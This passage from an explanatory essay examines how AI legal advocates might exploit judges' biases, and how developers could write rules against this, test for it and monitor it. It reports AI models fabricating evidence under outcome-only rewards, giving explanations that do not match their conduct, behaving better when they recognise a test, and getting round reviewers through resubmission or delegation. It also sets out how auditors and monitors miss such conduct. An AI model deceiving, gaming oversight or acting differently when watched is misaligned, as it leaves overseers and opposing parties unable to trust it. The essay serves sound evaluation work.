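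Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* uses "principals" for Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. A judge is none of these. Claude should still treat other people decently, for example by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. This rules out inventing a rival quote, but hardly settles whether Claude may open with an extreme figure. Some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a model built for litigation might follow different rules.

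### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. This helps the supervisor more than the employer, because lawyers' norms allow high demands. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An anchor weakens that ability in a judge, but she benefits from this value only if it covers everyone the model affects, not just the user.

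Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model may argue for one side if someone explicitly asks it to. OpenAI was once much more cautious. The defaults in its first draft of the rules, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included not trying to change anyone's mind, which would have made an AI advocate useless.

OpenAI (2025) makes the broadest commitment on manipulation, pledging not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this part unchanged. If an advocate used judges' profiles to choose anchors in thousands of cases, its influence would be both targeted and scaled. But the pledge does not define manipulation, and in the 2025 version it appears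 in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the instructions to the model.

Earlier instructions to the model were narrower. The February 2025 version, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, prohibited the model from facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". A similar rule about legal decisions would fit the judge's profile very well, but OpenAI wrote this one for politics. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes another rule from that period, which forbade lying, including by "omitting important context". If the model owed this duty to the judge, it would have to include the three months of skipped physiotherapy in the chronology. But it owed the duty mainly to the user, who already knows about the skipped physiotherapy.

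Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. An advocate would constantly face difficult cases, such as a demand for $350,000 when the record supports about $200,000.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Two bans in the EU AI Act concern manipulation and have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply to those who use a system as well as those who sell it, so a law firm could be liable along with the developer.

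Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

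Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

Suppose a court in an EU country heard the warehouse case, and the opening demand raised the award from €200,000 to €300,000. The demand could be a manipulative technique even though it is not subliminal, since the judge hears it clearly, and deceives nobody about the facts. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the bans describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases or other psychological weaknesses. The guidelines can also cover a system that learned to manipulate during training without anyone intending it. A developer who rewarded only winning therefore could not use the defence that it never asked for anchors.

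The condition about informed decisions is harder to meet. The judge has the medical notes, and the employer's lawyer can dispute the figure in front of her. The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion, which they associate with transparency and respect for autonomy. Human lawyers routinely open with high demands, and a court might hesitate to find that an AI advocate had appreciably impaired a judge's ability to make an informed decision by doing the same. It would also be hard to prove what the judge would have awarded without the high demand.

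The employer's loss could count as harm even though the judge loses nothing, because the article protects other people too and financial harm counts under the guidelines. A loss of €100,000 might ruin a small family firm but would barely affect a large insurer. It is also uncertain whether a loss to a company is harm to a "person" in the article's sense. A single anchored award therefore probably falls outside the ban. A developer whose system anchored awards in thousands of cases would have a weaker defence, since the guidelines take account of scale and cumulative effects.

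Article 5(1)(b) fits the case poorly. Neither the judge's susceptibility to large numbers nor her prejudice about accents has anything to do with age, disability or poverty. The supervisor may belong to a disadvantaged minority, but the advocate is trying to change the judge's behaviour, not his. The article better suits some negotiations, such as one in which a landlord's AI advocate uses a tenant's debts to push her into a ruinous lease.

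### Four candidate rules

A developer could try to write a simpler rule for advocates. The table applies four candidates to the four moves in the warehouse case.

| Rule for the advocate | Statute's text first | One-page chronology | Demand for $900,000 | Drawing attention to the accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no false statement | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Use only considerations relevant to the decision | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
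| Use no tactic you would be unwilling to disclose to the decision maker | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Use no tactic whose force would vanish if the decision maker noticed it | Permits | Permits | Probably permits | Forbids, if the judge would correct herself |

**A rule against false statements** is the easiest to check, but it permits far too much. If the judge faces an election next month, the advocate could pressure her by truthfully mentioning that the local newspaper is following the case and supports the worker.

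The rule **"only relevant considerations"** has to apply to what the advocate puts before the judge, not to every choice about presentation. Otherwise it would forbid the chronology, since the judge's liking for short documents has no bearing on the worker's hand. Read this way, the rule separates the four moves correctly.

But an advocate can also exploit a bias with relevant facts. In the falling-barrel problem, an advocate who repeated the true 90% figure and left the other numbers in an appendix would satisfy the rule, although many judges would draw the wrong conclusion.

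A rule could bar the advocate from doing **anything it would be unwilling to disclose**. The advocate could tell the judge, "We put the text first because you usually start there," but it could hardly tell her, "We asked for $900,000 because large numbers raise your awards." This rule also sorts all four moves correctly, and it resembles the warning sign about disclosure in Anthropic's constitution.

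The rule works poorly in the variant where the worker has the accent. His advocate could fairly respond to the judge's prejudice by relying on the medical notes and keeping his spoken testimony short, but the rule would forbid this because no sensible advocate would want to explain that choice to the judge. Lawyers also have good reasons to keep some choices confidential, such as not calling a friendly witness who performs badly under questioning.

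This rule is also difficult to apply to an AI system. A system trained to win, without a person's shame or fear of the consequences, might say it was willing to disclose any tactic, particularly if it never has to. The developer would do better to ask whether a fair-minded decision maker would object on learning of the tactic, although people will disagree about that as well.

**An AI advocate may use nothing that would stop working if noticed.** This rule fails on the best-documented bias in the warehouse case, though it may be the most natural way to describe manipulation. Warnings do little against anchors, so the $900,000 demand would probably keep much of its force even if the judge noticed it was an anchor, and the rule would permit it. The rule would also permit the questions about the accent if the judge knows she distrusts foreigners and sees nothing wrong with that. In a negotiation,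 it would forbid ordinary bluffing, which fails as soon as the other side recognises it.

A better test is whether a fair decision maker would want the tactic to influence her. A fair judge would want to be influenced by a good textual argument but not by an arbitrary number. But to apply this test, the developer needs a view about which influences are legitimate, and the relevance rule supplies one more directly.

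The relevance rule is probably the best starting point, with two additions. The advocate should give a basis in the record for any sum it requests, and it should not present a true point in a way likely to mislead the reader. The second addition would require the advocate to give the other barrel figures next to the 90%, and to mention the gap in physiotherapy if the chronology would otherwise suggest continuous treatment.

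These additions leave some disputes open. Devine's objection that nobody can calculate the price of pain applies to the first addition, so a reviewer would have to accept a wide range of sums, and the advocate could still choose the top of that range for its anchoring effect. The rule also does not determine how many times the worker may mention his daughter's coat. It would at least stop the advocate from asking for $900,000 without giving a reason, and the employer's lawyer could then attack that reason.

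### How a rule enters a system

The quickest method is to put the rule in the instructions the model receives with each task. A developer can change those instructions in minutes, but Wei and colleagues found that training on outcomes alone soon overrode them.

A developer can also build the rule into training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, discusses the constitution's role in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. The most useful examples for training an advocate would be close pairs, such as one brief that derives $250,000 from the medical notes and another that requests the same sum without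 explanation. Examples with a demand for $900,000 would teach it little about the cases people dispute.

Training a model on published rules does not guarantee that it follows them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier constitution for Claude. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but Constantin reports that OpenAI still acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

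A penalty in the reward changes what the advocate gains from breaking the rule. Suppose a forbidden tactic adds g to the expected reward, and an auditor model detects it with probability q. If each detection costs λ, the tactic stops paying when

λ > g / q

The auditor will also make mistakes. If a legitimate move adds h to the reward and the auditor wrongly flags it with probability f, the advocate keeps using that move only if

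λ < h / f

Suppose the $900,000 demand is worth 0.2 and the auditor catches it half the time, while the chronology is worth 0.05 and the auditor wrongly flags it 10% of the time. To deter the demand but not the chronology, the penalty must be between 0.4 and 0.5. If the auditor catches the demand only 30% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.67, which would also deter the chronology. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that an auditor can apply accurately is better than a subtler one that it cannot. An auditor can look in the record for the basis of a sum, but it has no comparable way to check what an advocate would be willing to disclose.

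The last method is to review drafts before they leave the system. A lawyer or a second AI model could compare each draft with the record and check the basis of every sum and the purpose of every question about how a witness speaks. In the supervisor's case, the reviewer could listen to the recording to hear whether his answers were really unclear.

Review works less well if the advocate can keep revising and resubmitting rejected drafts. If a reviewer misses a forbidden tactic 20% of the time, and the advocate submits five independent versions, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one gets through. The developer should limit the number of attempts and keep the rejected drafts. The advocate also shouldn't be able to pass the forbidden task to another AI system. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Spec rules out getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

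### Who may relax the rule

The worker may want the $900,000 demand, and his lawyer may agree, but whether they get it depends on who has authority over a rule against exploiting biases. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and the table shows what would happen if it placed such a rule at each level it described in 2025. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged in the new version.

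| Level of the rule | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, short of OpenAI rewriting the Spec |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users |
| Developer | The company that builds the legal product |
| User | That company, or the worker or his lawyer by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Any of them, even by implication |

If the rule sits at the lowest level, a lawyer who tells the system to "fight hard" might switch it off without meaning to. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where the company comes first, then operators, then users. Both arrangements give authority to the model's developer and its customers but none to the judge, the employer or the supervisor.

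Letting users relax a rule works well when the rule protects them. Someone who wants blunt criticism can reasonably tell a model to stop being tactful. But a rule against exploiting the judge's biases mainly protects the employer and the supervisor, and the worker cannot waive it on their behalf. The user should be able to make the rule stricter, for instance by ruling out bluffing in settlement talks, but not to relax it.

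The company that builds the legal product is not a good choice to write the rule either. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. That is sensible for most products, but in advocacy a firm that kept the rule might lose business to one that dropped it, because customers want to win and the people who lose as a result are not customers. The developers of the underlying models therefore have a reason to set a minimum standard, and courts or legislatures have a reason to impose the same one on everybody, including human lawyers.

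The new Spec moves a related rule slightly in the opposite direction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed control of side effects from a root-level principle to a user-level one. This may change little in practice. But if a developer treated harm to the other side as a side effect, a user could tell the model to disregard it.

A firm rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. In the variant where the worker has the accent, a high demand might bring the award back to what a fair judge would give. The advocate could report the suspected prejudice to the human lawyer and explain why it left the demand out. The lawyer could then name a higher figure and take responsibility for it. This allows exceptions in unusual cases without letting an AI system decide to make them in thousands of hearings. A worker without a lawyer would have this option only if he named the figure himself.

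The advocate should tell its client about such limits before starting work. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare an AI agent to a consultant who acts within a scope agreed with the client. A client who knows from the start that the advocate will not exploit a judge's biases can hire someone else, or at least won't discover the limit halfway through a trial.

### Courts and negotiations

The relevance rule would be too strict if applied unchanged to a negotiation. The shop's advocate couldn't offer 20 cents for a bottle of water without justifying the figure, even though the wholesaler can refuse. A looser version could allow unexplained opening offers and bluffs about how far the principal would go. It should still forbid appeals to prejudice, which are as demeaning in a negotiation as in court, and false statements about facts the other side can't check.

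The looser version suits two businesses that bargain regularly, but is much less suitable for a tenant who must find a home by Friday. When the other side is a consumer with no adviser and little time, the advocate should give reasons for its figures, as it would in court. A developer may find it hard to identify these cases automatically, so the stricter version is the safer default. The looser one should apply only when both parties have professional representation or both have agreed to it.

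A rule should treat claims reviewers and grant panels like courts, because their errors also harm policyholders and rival scientists, who have not agreed to take part in a negotiation.

The worker's claim could fall under both versions. The looser version would permit a demand for $900,000 in settlement talks, because the employer's lawyer values injuries for a living and can reject it. If the talks fail, the advocate would have to give the judge a figure it can support. It also shouldn't mention the earlier demand to her, since that can act as an anchor too.

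## Testing whether an AI advocate keeps to the rule

A developer who adopts the relevance rule still has to check whether the advocate follows it. Reading finished briefs is a poor way to check, because what looks like exploitation may have an innocent cause. A demand may be high because the advocate read the medical notes generously, and a witness may have repeated an answer because the microphone failed. An experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest of the case fixed can separate these causes from exploitation. Of the three experiments described here, only the side-swap test has a close published version. The judge-swap and candor tests are proposals, though researchers have built parts of both.

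### The judge-swap test

In a judge-swap test, the advocate prepares the same case several times, and only the judge's profile changes. For the warehouse case, a developer could run it in five steps:

1. Fix the record, the worker's instructions and the model's settings.
2. Write a plain profile of the judge, and four more that each add one entry: her textual approach to statutes, her liking for a short chronology, her response to large figures, or her distrust of foreign accents.
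3. Have the advocate write many drafts for each profile, because a model's drafts differ by chance even when its instructions stay the same.
4. Give assessors the drafts in pairs, without the profiles, and have them list every difference in content, order and emphasis.
5. Show the assessors the profiles, and have them sort each difference into tailoring to a legal outlook, a working preference, a cognitive bias or a prejudice, or mark it as unrelated to the profile.

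Suppose 10% of the drafts for the plain profile demand a sum with no basis in the record, and 30% of those for the judge who responds to large figures do. About 60 drafts per profile would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Ruling out rare misconduct takes more drafts. If none of 100 drafts draws attention to the supervisor's accent, the true rate could still be about 3%, and an advocate used in 5,000 hearings might then do so about 150 times.

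An advocate that demands $900,000 from every judge would show no difference between profiles, so the assessors should also check each draft against the record, including those for the plain profile.

A profile that openly describes a judge's prejudice is also rather artificial. A developer could instead supply past rulings that reflect the prejudice and leave the advocate to find it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) builds a profile of a judge's legal outlook by scoring each of the judge's past opinions on 14 questions and combining the scores. It then measures how much the profile improves a model's prediction of the judge's answer in a new case, compared with a control that has neither the profile nor the judge's name. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) varies the profiles of simulated jurors who hear emotional statements from defendants. Neither paper examines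 whether an advocate changes its argument to suit the person deciding.

### The side-swap test

A judge-swap test shows what the advocate does, but not whether its behavior affects anyone's decision. Researchers can measure that effect by having each side use the same tactic in turn.

Suppose the supervisor testifies that the worker was lifting boxes again within two months, and a colleague of the worker contradicts him. Both witnesses have foreign accents. The researchers write two versions of the record, one in which the warehouse's scanner logs support the supervisor and one in which they support the colleague. For each version, they make two recordings of the hearing. In one, the worker's advocate makes the supervisor repeat his answers, and in the other, the employer's advocate does this to the colleague. Each participant hears one recording and decides which witness to believe.

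As in the detective-story experiment, each side uses the tactic as often when it is right as when it is wrong. So if participants believe the supervisor less when he is the one repeating himself, the cause is the tactic, not the merits of his case. Liu and colleagues have released all 68 of their debates for others to reuse.

Comparing the two sides also saves participants. If the expected shares in two groups are p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about this many people in each group:

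n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table uses the 8.6-point shift from the detective stories and assumes that, without a tactic, people would split evenly.

| Comparison | Expected shares | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic on one side, or no tactic | 58.6% and 50% | About 520 | About 1,040 |
| Tactic on one side, or on the other | 58.6% and 41.4% | About 130 | About 260 |

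Swapping sides doubles the gap, and the number of people needed falls with the square of the gap, so the test needs only a quarter as many. Liu and colleagues had about 150 people on each side when they pooled their four tactics, but only about 37 on each side for any one tactic. With groups that small, a test has about a one in three chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points, so their failure to find a significant effect for a single tactic is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

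The swap allows a smaller sample only if the tactic works equally well for both sides. If repetition hurt the supervisor but not the colleague, the gap would stay at 8.6 points, and 130 people per group would be too few. Even with the swap, detecting a true shift of only 4.3 points would require about 530 people per group. A careful researcher would include a group that is not exposed to any tactic and recruit well above the minimum.

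Testing for anchoring may need fewer participants, because an award is a sum of money and carries more information than a yes or no. The employer's equivalent of the $900,000 demand would be an unsupported offer of, say, $10,000. For averages, the formula becomes n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the expected difference divided by the standard deviation of awards. Bystranowski and colleagues' pooled estimate for high against low anchors, a d of 0.91, gives about 19 people per group. If the true effect is half as large, the test needs about 76 per group, or 152 in all. That is feasible even with real judges, since Guthrie and colleagues tested 167 in one study.

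### The candor test

In a candor test, the developer hides something in the case file that would harm the client, then checks whether the advocate discloses it when, and only when, the rules require disclosure. The table shows how Model Rule 3.3 applies to the warehouse case.

| What the file contains | Circumstances | What the advocate should do |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by the state's highest court that reads the statute narrowly | The employer has not cited it | Disclose it to the judge |
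| The same decision | The employer has cited it | Nothing further, though it will probably want to respond |
| A similar decision from another state | The employer has not cited it | It may leave the decision out |
| Three months of skipped physiotherapy | Both sides are at the hearing | It may leave the gap out, but may not imply continuous treatment |
| The same gap | Only the worker's side is before the judge, as in some urgent applications | Disclose it |

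The cases that require no disclosure matter as much as the others. If the test included only cases that require disclosure, an advocate could get a perfect score while betraying its client by volunteering every weakness in the client's position.

The developer should record separately whether the advocate found the decision, told the human lawyer about it and put it in the draft. These records help distinguish an advocate that searched badly and never opened the decision from one that read it and concealed it by leaving it out. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) draws a similar distinction for invented citations. It classes a lawyer's unknowing use of one mainly as a failure of competence and diligence. The duty of candor applies once the lawyer learns that the citation is false, or has strong reason to suspect it, and relies on it anyway.

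Instructions about confidentiality could easily change the result. *Trilemma* (2026) tested seven openly available models on an office task that involved a private preference against working with a colleague. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the AI agents disclosed the preference. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%, but the agents also deceived people more under these instructions. A law firm will normally tell its advocate to protect the client's confidences, so the test should include such an instruction. It should also include a client who asks the advocate to leave out the adverse decision. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which compares honesty rules across professions, treats the duty to the court as one that a client cannot waive.

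Models may be better at keeping secrets than at making required disclosures. *TenetBench* (2026) tested models against Russian professional codes of ethics. The models' answers avoided conflict with the code 61% of the time when the duty was to protect confidential information, and 28% of the time for all other duties. Those codes cover many kinds of work, so the gap may not hold in court.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) tests which information an agent discloses on behalf of its principal, but it deliberately excludes cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. A candor test would cover exactly those cases. A developer could borrow a scoring feature from *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work. *PLawBench* deducts one or two points for a typing error but reduces the score to zero for advising a client to falsify evidence or evade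 discovery. In a candor test, a well-written brief should likewise not make up for concealing a decision.

### Auditor models and human raters

A developer can't pay people to read every draft, so auditor models will do most of the reading. Researchers usually check such a model by comparing its labels with people's. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

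κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review their auditor's verdicts on 11 strategies in 30 transcripts. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and kappa was 0.81. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, mainly because most strategies are absent from most transcripts.

A kappa of 0.81 is high, but the students reviewed the auditor's verdicts instead of labelling the transcripts from scratch, so those verdicts may have anchored them. The 30 transcripts also came from untrained prosecutors and prosecutors trained with a penalty. None came from prosecutors trained only on outcomes, which fabricated the most.

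Wei and colleagues found that their auditor couldn't reliably spot fabrication when they simply asked it to. Instead, they had it match the prosecutor's claims to a numbered list of evidence and extract specific facts that were not on the list. An auditor for the warehouse advocate could similarly name the items in the record that support each sum.

Akbulut and colleagues report that their auditor was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples of eight manipulative cues. On a set with many borderline cases, its accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3%.

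Even the first figure would cause trouble in practice. The published results for the clear examples imply that the auditor caught 93.8% of the cues and wrongly flagged about 4.6% of clean replies. Suppose an advocate exploits a bias in 20 of 1,000 briefs. An equally accurate auditor would catch about 19 of them, but it would also flag about 45 clean briefs, so roughly 70% of its flags would be false alarms. The developer can still estimate the overall rate of misconduct:

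true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the share of clean briefs the auditor wrongly flags, and s is the share of exploitative briefs it catches. With 6.4% of briefs flagged, the estimate is (0.064 − 0.046) / (0.938 − 0.046), or about 2%, which is correct. But the method fails if the auditor makes different errors on legal briefs than on the examples used to check it.

Human raters do not provide a firm standard either. Akbulut and colleagues had experts on manipulation label a small number of difficult replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the auditor and −0.046 with lay raters. The researchers suggest that the auditor captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people did. That may be right, but agreement of 0.15 is still very low.

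Raters would probably agree more if developers asked them narrower questions, such as "Which medical note supports this sum?" instead of "Is this demand manipulative?" Two raters can compare the notes they pick, but the broader question depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers dispute.

### Unlisted tactics and unreliable explanations

An auditor that works from a list of tactics will miss any that are not on it and may approve any that the list wrongly permits. The list that Wei and colleagues used, for example, wrongly permits anchoring. To look for unlisted tactics, a developer could have another system rewrite each brief plainly, keeping the same facts, authorities and requested sums, and give some readers the original and others the rewrite. If the original won more often, the difference would be due to its presentation, and assessors could look for the cause. They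 might find only that the original was clearer, which would be acceptable.

Counting tactics is also a poor way to measure their effect. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the model told to manipulate used the eight cues more than three times as often as the other model in conversations about public policy, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other people with more. A developer who penalised all eight cues equally might therefore reduce the count without much reducing the advocate's improper influence.

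Asking the advocate for its reasons can't replace these tests, because its stated reasoning may not match its conduct, as with the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A judge-swap test relies on the advocate's drafts instead of its explanations. If the advocate raises its demand only before the judge who responds to large figures, the developer doesn't need it to admit why.

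### Advocates that recognise a test

An advocate may behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of every behavioural test, and reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The effect can be large. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when one added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result comes from a single task and is very tentative, according to its author. If an advocate's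 conduct shifted as much, a candor test that it recognised would understate how often it broke the rule by a factor of about five.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Some models recognise tests without saying so, so Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their words. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how those choices changed.

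A developer could run each test of an AI advocate with and without a line saying that it is a test. A large difference in the model's behaviour would be a warning, but the lack of one might only mean that the model recognised both versions as tests. Real files from closed cases, used with the clients' consent, would be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. To test candor, the developer could look for a closed case that already contains an adverse decision instead of planting one.

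### What existing evaluations cover

AI laboratories now test for manipulation, but mostly of the person talking to the model. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, causing severe harm. The company assesses models including Gemini 3 Pro with tests like those of Akbulut and colleagues, which had 10,101 participants. Akbulut and colleagues did not test the use of AI to write material meant to influence someone else, such as a brief that an AI advocate drafts for a lawyer to sign.

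Anthropic has a somewhat closer test, of influence campaigns in which a model tries to sway outsiders on a user's behalf. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and the targets were simulated. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often obeyed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low. This matters for advocacy because a false statement in a small claim could look harmless.

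Tests of agents that act for a client focus on loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) flags fabrication and deception as well as leaks and missed instructions, and counts a conversation as harmful if any flag applies. The total mixes harm to the other side with harm to the client. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns duties from agency law into events that a program can check. Its main measure of success requires a correct outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. It reports candor separately, so an agent could succeed on the main measure even if it made a false statement.

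| Evaluation | What it measures | Main result | Does someone outside the conversation's two parties decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulative cues and their effect on people | More cues did not reliably mean more influence | No |
| Anthropic | Influence campaigns | Inconclusive | No, though the simulated targets are outsiders |
| *Trilemma* | Disclosure under confidentiality instructions | Disclosure fell from 71% to 1% | No |
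| *TenetBench* | Conformity with professional codes | Much higher for confidentiality than for other duties | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Tactics learned from an outcome-only reward | Fabrication rose sharply | No, the AI juror who decides is one of the two parties |
| Suttle and Lillis | How far verdicts depend on the advocate | Stronger advocates won more often | Yes, an AI judge |
| Liu and colleagues | The effect of assigned tactics on verdicts | A shift of 8.6 points | Yes, a person |

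None of these evaluations both lets an advocate choose its own tactics and measures how those tactics affect a human deciding between two sides. A developer could fill this gap by using the drafts from a judge-swap test in a side-swap test.

### Monitoring advocates in use

An advocate can pass every test and still change its behaviour after release, when it meets new kinds of case or its developer trains it further. Monitoring results can catch this, but slowly. Detecting an 8.6-point change in one judge's rulings would take about 520 cases in which the advocate had her profile and 520 in which it did not, or more than ten years if she heard 100 such cases a year. Pooling results across judges would be faster but could hide a tactic that works on only a few of them. Checking many judges separately would flag some by chance.

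Monitoring what the advocate does would be quicker. For each case, a developer could note the first sum the advocate requests, the sum that reviewers think the record supports, and how often each witness had to repeat an answer. If the advocate usually asks for 1.2 times the supported sum, but for three times as much before judges whose profiles mention large figures, a few dozen cases could reveal the difference. The developer could also withhold the profile in a randomly chosen tenth of cases. Any consistent difference in the drafts would then come from the profile and not from the kind of client who appears before a particular judge.

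A higher win rate with the profile would not prove misconduct, because leading with the right legal argument also wins cases, so someone would still have to read the drafts.

No single party has all the information needed for the test. A court sees filings from many advocates, but not the profiles or the rejected drafts. A developer may have the drafts but never learn the award. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality, so an outside auditor would need permission or a legal power to inspect. In France, comparing results by named judge could break the ban on profiling. Elsewhere, the monitoring records would amount to a detailed profile of each judge, so the developer would have to keep them away from the advocate and out of its training data.

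Public monitoring already works reasonably well for invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also notes that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A similar register of unsupported demands would depend on opposing lawyers to report them, and would be most useful if courts required every demand to include supporting evidence.
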